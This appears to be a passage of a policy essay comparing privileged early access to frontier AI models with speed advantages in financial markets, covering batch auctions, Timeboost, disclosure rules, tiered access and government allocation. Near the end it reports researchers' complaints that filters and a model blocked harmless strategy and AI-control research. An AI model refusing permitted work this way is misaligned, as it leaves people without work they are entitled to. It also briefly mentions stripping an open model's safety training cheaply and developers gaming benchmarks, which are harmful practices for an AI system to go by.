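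The SEC rejected Cboe's proposed delay in February 2020, ruling that Cboe had not shown it was fair to the traders it would slow down. Six months later the SEC approved a new type of order on IEX that changes its own price when a formula predicts the market is about to move. Any trader can use that order. Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court and lost in 2022.

### Why exchanges keep the race going

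Large exchanges have shown little interest in ending the race, partly because they make money from it. Budish and colleagues estimate that in 2015 the three main American exchange groups charged an average of $0.0001 a share for trading, or one cent per 100 shares, and earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling fast data and co-location. If that revenue grew by 10% a year, it would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

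Trading fees are low because a customer can buy the same share on any exchange. But a trader who wants to win speed races on Nasdaq needs a place next to its computers, which only Nasdaq can sell.

In Budish and colleagues' economic model, an exchange can profit greatly by being the only one to adopt batch auctions. Suppose six fast firms compete for a prize of 9 cents a minute on three exchanges. The exchanges can collect at most 30% of the prize by selling speed, or 0.9 cents each if they share it equally. They can't take more because the trading firms could move their offers to a cheaper exchange. If one exchange switches to batch auctions, nobody can snipe there, so its spreads narrow and all the trading moves to it. It can then charge fees worth more than 7.5 cents a minute and still be the cheapest place to trade.

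But its rivals can copy the new rules. Once a second exchange does, competition pushes trading fees back to zero, and neither exchange has any speed left to sell. All three exchanges then earn nothing, whereas each had been earning 0.9 cents. In the example, the first exchange to change its rules is sure to gain only if the time before anyone copies it accounts for at least 12% of the present value of all future business (0.9 divided by 7.5). An exchange that expects rivals to copy it within months is better off keeping its existing rules.

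Budish and colleagues conclude that regulators needn't force every exchange to switch to batch auctions. They could forbid rivals from copying the first exchange to switch for a year or two, as drug regulators do for some medicines that companies can't patent, or make it cheaper to open a new exchange. IEX reportedly raised over $100 million before it won approval. Investors could in principle pay for a batch exchange themselves, but sniping costs each of them so little that few have a reason to organise.

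The Chicago Stock Exchange fits this account. It was small and earned little from speed, so it had little to lose from a one-sided delay. Larger exchanges opposed its plan to introduce one, and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. Many exchanges also have a motive to prefer continuous trading, because they earn more when volume rises, and volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading.

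The claim that a lone batch exchange would win all the trading has much less support. It assumes that every investor's order goes to the cheapest exchange, counting the cost of sniping, but brokers choose where to send orders and may have other priorities. European batch auctions have operated for years without coming to dominate trading, although they are not a full test because the same operators often run order books alongside them.

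### Giving everyone the same start

Many exchanges leave the order book unchanged and equalise the conditions for using it. An exchange may connect every customer in a data centre to its trading computers with a cable of the same length, coiling the excess for customers whose machines are closer. A signal travels about 65 centimetres through fibre in the 3.2 nanoseconds at issue in the Eurex dispute. European rules require trading venues to offer customers of the same co-location service the same conditions, including cable length.

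Equal-length cables stop an exchange from favouring one customer over another, but they don't end sniping, which happens even among equally fast firms. Firms also still compete on speed in areas the exchange doesn't control, such as microwave towers and their own software.

Fair-disclosure rules apply the same idea to news. Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD has required a listed American company that tells analysts or investors something important to tell the public at the same time. If a manager discloses something by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within a day. The company can share information privately with people who agree to keep it secret, such as its lawyers. The rule covers only what companies disclose about themselves, so it did not stop Thomson Reuters from selling the University of Michigan's survey results two seconds early.

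Such a rule can prevent long, hidden head starts like the one that subscribers to company filings had. It is less useful against short ones, because traders with the fastest computers still act first. It can also reduce how much information reaches the market. The economists Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira found that after Regulation FD some small companies lost the attention of analysts and had to pay more to raise money. Analysts who could no longer get private briefings apparently had less reason to follow these companies.

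### Selling first place openly

A market can also auction priority, so that traders' money goes to the market's owners rather than into faster equipment. The blockchain network Arbitrum has done this since April 2025 with a system called Timeboost. Each minute, traders submit sealed bids for an express lane, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The winner's transactions go straight through, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds.

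*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) examined 494,608 auctions for Arbitrum's express lane up to April 2026 and found that three firms won 99.74% of them. The trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute together won 77%, and most of the rest went to Kairos, which resells access to the lane. Anyone could bid, but half the auctions received at most two bids. The winners mainly traded on price gaps between Arbitrum and large cryptocurrency exchanges, so the lane went to the firms that were best at that kind of arbitrage.

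The auctions raised about $7.1 million for the organisation that governs Arbitrum, or roughly $14 a minute. Messias and Torres's figures imply that the four main buyers paid about 43% of the arbitrage profit measured in their express lanes. The true share may be lower, because the data don't cover every trading service on the network, but a substantial part of the profit still went to Arbitrum.

That income shrank when the bidders competed less. In February 2026 Kairos began to offer a dedicated service for this kind of arbitrage, charging by the transaction instead of by the minute. Selini and Wintermute then started to rent from Kairos and bid less often themselves. If the three highest bids for a minute are $30, $20 and $3, the winner pays the second-highest bid, $20. If the $20 bidder rents from the winner instead, the price drops to $3. On Arbitrum, the average price fell to $5.65, from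 between $10 and $30, and Kairos won about 91% of the auctions.

Timeboost's designers also wanted it to reduce duplicate transactions. Messias and Torres doubt that it did, because 30% of express-lane transactions failed. But the failure rate for all transactions on Arbitrum fell slightly, from 13.8% to 12.6%, and they don't report how often the same traders' transactions failed before the auctions began. Capponi and Zhu's finding that duplicates fell relative to similar networks is better evidence, though their data end too early to cover the rise in failures after Kairos took over.

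Everyone else on the network faces the 200-millisecond delay even when the winner has nothing to send. On average, winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks (the batches in which Arbitrum records transactions) during their minute. Messias and Torres suggest shorter rounds, or several winners sharing the lane, so that smaller firms could afford to take part. Competition among more winners might also reduce arbitrage profits, but the traders whose outdated prices they exploit would still lose money.

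## Rules for sharing out access to frontier models

Exchanges and financial regulators have tried most of the rules that could govern early access to AI. The table pairs each rule with its closest precedent in trading.

| Rule | Precedent | What it needs | Whom it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone on the same day | Regulation FD; the Michigan index from 2015 | Safeguards that are ready for the public | Small firms and firms abroad | Defenders lose their head start |
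| Fixed release dates | Batch auctions | Rival developers that keep to the same dates | Firms slightly behind the leaders | Finished models sit unused |
| Published limit on the head start | Speed bumps of a known length | A clock that starts with the first outside user | Customers who can wait | Less time for repairs |
| Larger early group of competing firms | The dozen early clients for the Michigan index | Members that compete with one another | The members' customers | More chances of a leak; tougher rivals for firms still outside |
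| Published admission criteria with appeal | Equal terms for co-location | Appeals that end before the head start does | Qualified firms without connections | Paperwork, and attempts to game the criteria |
| Paid or auctioned priority | Arbitrum's express lane | Several independent bidders | The seller | The richest buyers win |
| Allocation by government | None close | Public criteria and an independent check | Defenders that developers overlook | Favouritism; exclusion of foreigners |

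### What a common release date can fix

A developer can obey a same-day rule either by letting everyone in sooner or by making its partners wait. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have kept its twenty partners away from GPT-5.6 until 9 July. Their rivals would no longer have been at a disadvantage, but they would not have got the model any sooner, and any useful work the partners did with it in those 13 days would have come later.

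The rule would also have to cover firms that test a model before its launch. It could follow Regulation FD, which lets a company share news privately with people who agree to keep it secret. Similarly, a developer could let a payments firm test a model if the firm agrees only to report problems and not to use the model in its business yet.

Fixed release dates borrow the idea of the batch auction, in which a lead of δ matters only in a fraction δ/τ of cases, where τ is the interval between auctions. For a preview, the same ratio gives the share of a release cycle during which early users have a better model than everyone else. A 14-day preview in a 60-day cycle gives

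δ / τ = 14 / 60 ≈ 23%.

In the trading example, a lead of 100 microseconds was 0.1% of a 100-millisecond batch. To bring a preview down to 0.1% of the time between releases, a developer with a 60-day release cycle would have to end it after 86 minutes. A developer that kept a 14-day preview would have to release a new model only once every 38 years. Sixty days is a round figure, but Anthropic's last three general releases were 84 and 69 days apart, and a 14-day preview would still take up 17% and 20% of those gaps. The 63-day head start on Mythos Preview would have lasted longer than the whole 60-day cycle.

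Common release dates could still remove small leads between developers. Suppose all developers released models only on shared dates 60 days apart, and one finished a model two days before its rival. Both models would normally come out together. But there would be a 1 in 30 chance that a release date fell within those two days, and the first developer's customers would then have the better model for 60 days. Averaged over both cases, the lead would still be two days. If the first developer finished three weeks ahead, the chance of a 60-day lead would rise to 35%.

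Batch auctions work better than common release dates for models because traders who meet the same deadline compete on price, which removes their advantage. Batch auctions also delay trades by only milliseconds, while each finished model would wait an average of 30 days for release. Rival developers that agreed on release dates might also break competition law.

No release date affects a gated model that never reaches the public in full. Its users are ahead for 100% of every cycle.

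### Limiting the head start

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a maximum period for government review, after which a developer could release its model by default. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name their legal authority and give written reasons. A developer could make a similar promise about previews it runs itself.

The limit has to count every early user, including the government. If officials used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows them and partners then had early access for another 14, the government would have the better model for 44 days, or 73% of a 60-day cycle.

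A published end date also lets outsiders wait. A hospital choosing a software supplier can postpone its decision by two weeks if it knows every bidder will have the same model by then. OpenAI promised a general release of GPT-5.6 within weeks but gave no date, so its partners' potential customers couldn't plan around the release.

Commercial previews and security programmes need different time limits. Two weeks is a long time for commercial partners to win customers without competition, but it is only about as long as maintainers took on average to fix a serious flaw. Even with a short limit, commercial partners can keep customers they sign in the first few days.

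### Choosing the early users

Which firms a developer gives access to can matter more than how many. Suppose it can give access to twenty. If it picks one firm from each of twenty industries, each gets an advantage over all its competitors. If it picks the twenty main firms in one industry, competition between them removes much of the advantage and lowers prices for their customers. But smaller firms in that industry are worse off than under the first option, because they face twenty well-equipped rivals instead of one.

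A larger group is also harder to keep secure. If each member has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 20 members and 63% with 200.

According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had approved access by August, and nobody had published the criteria. De Mooy wants the criteria made public, and wants developers whose models the government restricts to get written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. Firms that fail to get access would also need a quick appeal. A 30-day appeal would take too long to help a firm seeking a place in a 14-day preview, though it would help one that wants a gated version with no end date.

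An auction would turn some of what early users gain from their lead into revenue, but it would also give the developer a reason to keep the model scarce. Suppose a two-week lead is worth $30 million to a firm that has it alone, and $1 million each to twenty firms that share it. The developer can earn up to $30 million by admitting one firm, but at most $20 million by admitting all twenty. An auction also doesn't account for benefits to the public, since a hedge fund can outbid a water company whose failure would harm far more people. Paying for priority makes more sense for faster service, as with Anthropic's fast mode, where the buyer uses more of a scarce resource and nobody else loses access.

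### Government allocation

A government that picks a model's early users intervenes more than the SEC, which can approve or reject an exchange's speed bump but doesn't choose which traders may skip it.

The best argument for rules on who gets access to frontier models is that developers overlook some defenders. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) proposed "differential access", or shaping access to AI so that defenders gain on attackers. Everyone would get low-risk abilities, selected defenders would get riskier ones first, and the most dangerous would stay under tight limits. IAPS, the think tank behind that proposal, later argued in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved in the developers' own programmes, and that developers lack the government's classified knowledge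 of threats.

Access alone may do little for such organisations. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit their systems, and send engineers to install them. They point to an American programme spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems. They also accept that restricted access delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides users into those with access and those without.

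The White House order does a little to share out access, telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. By July, officials seem to have been doing much more. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was deciding which companies could use new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, now needed government approval. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

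The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August but, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, had not published it by 13 October. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out. Seeing the rules early gives a company a head start, because it can prepare while its rivals guess. Open-source developers may have less to prepare for, because the plan would exempt lower-cost open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. That exemption also limits what any government list can achieve, because attackers and excluded firms can turn to an open model once it is good enough.

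Several bills before Congress in the summer would have put parts of the process into law. De Mooy describes one, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as requiring independent audits and security tests of frontier systems. After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight in the coming year and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

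### Testing the 2026 previews against the early-news cases

Four conditions helped explain why releasing the Michigan index early did less harm than delivering company filings early. The table applies them to the two main AI cases.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 preview | Gated Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders know about the head start? | Yes, but not the criteria for choosing partners | Yes, from 7 April, though many partners had started weeks before |
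| How long was it? | 13 days, with no end date announced at the start | 63 days for general abilities; no end date for cybersecurity |
| How many had it? | About twenty; how many were rivals is unclear | About 50 at first, and about 200 from June; some, such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, were rivals |
| Could outsiders stay out of the market meanwhile? | Rarely, but they could use other public models | Rarely in business; not at all in security, where the attacker picks the moment |

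Both cases look better than the company filings on the first condition, because firms without access knew they lacked it. They look worse than the Michigan index on the last condition, because a software contractor can't stop bidding for work for two weeks the way an investor can stop trading for five minutes.

How much a head start helps depends on how long it takes to use. Two seconds were plenty for a trading program. Thirteen days may be too short to decide who wins many large contracts, which often take months to negotiate, but 63 days could decide quite a few.

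The most important missing facts are about what the partners did with their access. OpenAI and its partners don't appear to have published what the partners used GPT-5.6 for, or whether any of them took customers from firms outside the preview. For Mythos Preview, the missing facts are when each partner started and how much of its use was ordinary commercial work. The developers could provide much of this from their usage records without naming anyone.

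### Duties for suppliers

Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck* sets out detailed duties for AI suppliers that compete with their customers. The first, equal service, bars a supplier from giving its own products materially better service than it gives similar outside customers. To check this, auditors would send identical requests through the supplier's own product and its programming interface at the same time of day over several months, then compare delays and error rates.

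The match can't be exact, because a supplier's own product often adds search tools or stored answers. Besanson therefore suggests tolerating a gap of 0.10 to 0.15 on the model's 0-to-1 scale of service quality, though the model doesn't produce those numbers. A supplier would also have to record how its assistants choose between its own tools and other companies', and could not punish customers for using a rival.

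For gated models, Besanson adds a duty of openness with three parts. The supplier must publish its reason for the restriction in advance. It must admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors. It must also publish the technical conditions for a wider release and review them regularly. Besanson would presume a genuine safety restriction acceptable if it meets all three requirements.

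Besanson judged in April that Project Glasswing met these requirements. On a strict reading, it failed the second, because Anthropic had admitted only about 50 organisations but thought that hundreds of thousands of users would probably need such tools. The third is hard to verify, because Anthropic made release conditional on safeguards that it considered good enough, and outsiders could not tell how close it was to having them.

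The duties might not apply to Glasswing. They cover only suppliers that meet all four tests, including a score above 0.5 for how widely the supplier competes with its own customers. Besanson scores Anthropic at 0.30 in cybersecurity and 0.50 in coding tools. A regulator that wanted to cover gated models would have to drop that test for them.

### Three tiers of access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take the decision away from suppliers. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would assign each AI system to one of three tiers:

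- **Learning:** anyone may use or download these systems, whose abilities developers deliberately limit.
- **Exploration:** researchers and businesses use stronger systems, with registration and identity checks that tighten as abilities grow.
- **Frontier:** only vetted organisations may use the strongest systems, with full records of use and no public downloads.

Opponents of allowing downloads of frontier models argue that a developer can't monitor or withdraw a copy that someone else holds. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid a large open model's safety training for less than $200.

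A system goes into the highest tier that any of four tests indicates: its abilities, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. A developer therefore couldn't avoid controls by calling a powerful model educational. But a shop that wanted a frontier model for its bookkeeping would need vetting, because somebody else could use the same model for an attack.

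Tiered access would probably widen the commercial gap between vetted organisations and everyone else. If the top tier always held the best models, vetted organisations would have a permanent head start. If regulators instead fixed the capability thresholds for that tier, ordinary models would gradually improve past them, and more and more businesses would need approval for everyday work.

### The same models for outside researchers

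Safety researchers outside the laboratories have a separate claim to early access, since most of them don't compete with a developer's customers. *Model access for third-parties* calls for giving them the same models as the developers' own staff, and forecasts how a constant three-month delay could come to matter more. In its forecast, the best private model in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the speedups are 84-fold and 9-fold. These figures are speculative, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because outside researchers mostly do work that AI speeds up less.

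Economists could measure the London trading races only because a regulator had the power to demand the exchange's messages. Researchers who study AI need a similar right to see what they are studying, and freedom to publish what they find. The drawback is that more people would have access worth stealing, at organisations that may be easier to hack than a large developer.

Some researchers already have part of this access. According to a comment below the essay, METR, which evaluates AI models, said publicly that OpenAI had given it GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards so it could run tests before release. The essay's main proposal is broader and would let researchers use such models to speed up their own work.

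### Who should decide

OpenAI complied with the government's request for a preview, but its announcement opposed making it a "long-term default". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer. Every week of delay costs OpenAI sales, so it would probably object even to a well-run process. Its complaint about individual approvals is stronger, because a government can test a model without choosing who buys it.

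The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. Those aims justify giving some defenders early access, but they don't explain why the criteria have to be secret. De Mooy notes that the government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

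Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of an administration that quietly makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

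Anthropic itself decided to restrict access to Mythos Preview until it had safeguards it trusted, and it has called for stronger safeguards as models improve. A developer knows its model better than any official does, but it also earns money from the customers it favours and competes with some of those it leaves out.

Investors mostly want to know the rules in advance. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, says he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". In the same article, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calls the government's intervention very bad news for investors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access could cost America its lead. Fixed rules have a weakness too. The start-up founder Siméon Campos expects developers to game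 whatever benchmarks the rules rely on.

Foreign customers have no say in these decisions. Leicht warns that the United States may start using access as leverage in unrelated disputes, or give its own companies priority for scarce computing power. The White House has already blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, though it later reversed the decision, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cites The Telegraph.

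Leicht advises allied countries to offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models. If a company broke the deal, the country could cut off the power. Such a contract would not have overridden the directive of 12 June, which bound Anthropic regardless of what it had promised its customers. Leicht answers that American companies with expensive data centres abroad would lobby against such orders. The plan may work for a country with energy to spare, but the data centres take years to build, and a small country without spare energy would gain little.

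### Separating dangerous uses from a commercial lead

Giving everyone equal access would be reckless if a model could help anyone break into a hospital's computers. That danger is a reason to restrict use of the model for hacking, but it doesn't by itself justify giving a few firms a better bookkeeping tool two weeks before their rivals.

Anthropic's releases since June show that a developer can often separate the two, because the public and gated versions have performed almost equally well outside the filtered subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is another example, as it differs from the public model mainly in refusing fewer requests.

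The separation works less well for people whose harmless work resembles something dangerous. In comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one safety researcher called the cybersecurity filters a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another, at the research group Forethought, said that Fable 5 often blocked strategy work that consisted of reviewing documents and thinking problems through. These complaints show that a filter can create a gap in access in fields it was never meant to cover, but they are few and date from the model's first days, and Anthropic has since narrowed its filters.

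The GPT-5.6 preview made no such separation, because the public had to wait for all three models, whatever they wanted to use them for. OpenAI had spent several weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards before the preview began. The extra 13 days gave the government time for its own tests, but those tests didn't require giving twenty companies early access for their own business.

Anthropic had a better excuse in April, when it had no filter it trusted. A developer without such a filter could still give defenders early access on the condition that they use the model only to secure systems, and could check their usage records until the general release. Anthropic gave its partners access for that purpose, though it isn't clear how strictly it policed other uses. Such a condition can't remove the whole advantage of early access, because a cloud company can sell better security.

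Some firms' business depends on the restricted ability. Security testers are paid to hack their clients' systems, and a drug developer may need exactly the biology that a filter blocks. No filter can give these firms equal access while keeping the ability from the public. The fairest remedy is to admit all qualified competitors at the same time and on the same terms. Anthropic's application process, in place since October, comes closer to this than the list of firms it hand-picked in April.

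Access rules are even harder to set for AI research. The commenters knew of programmes that exempt security teams from the filters, but of none that exempt people who study or build AI. A model that greatly speeds up AI development could be dangerous if used carelessly, and the same ability is valuable to almost every software company. A filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of ordinary programming, and any firm with an exemption would have a large commercial lead over firms without one.
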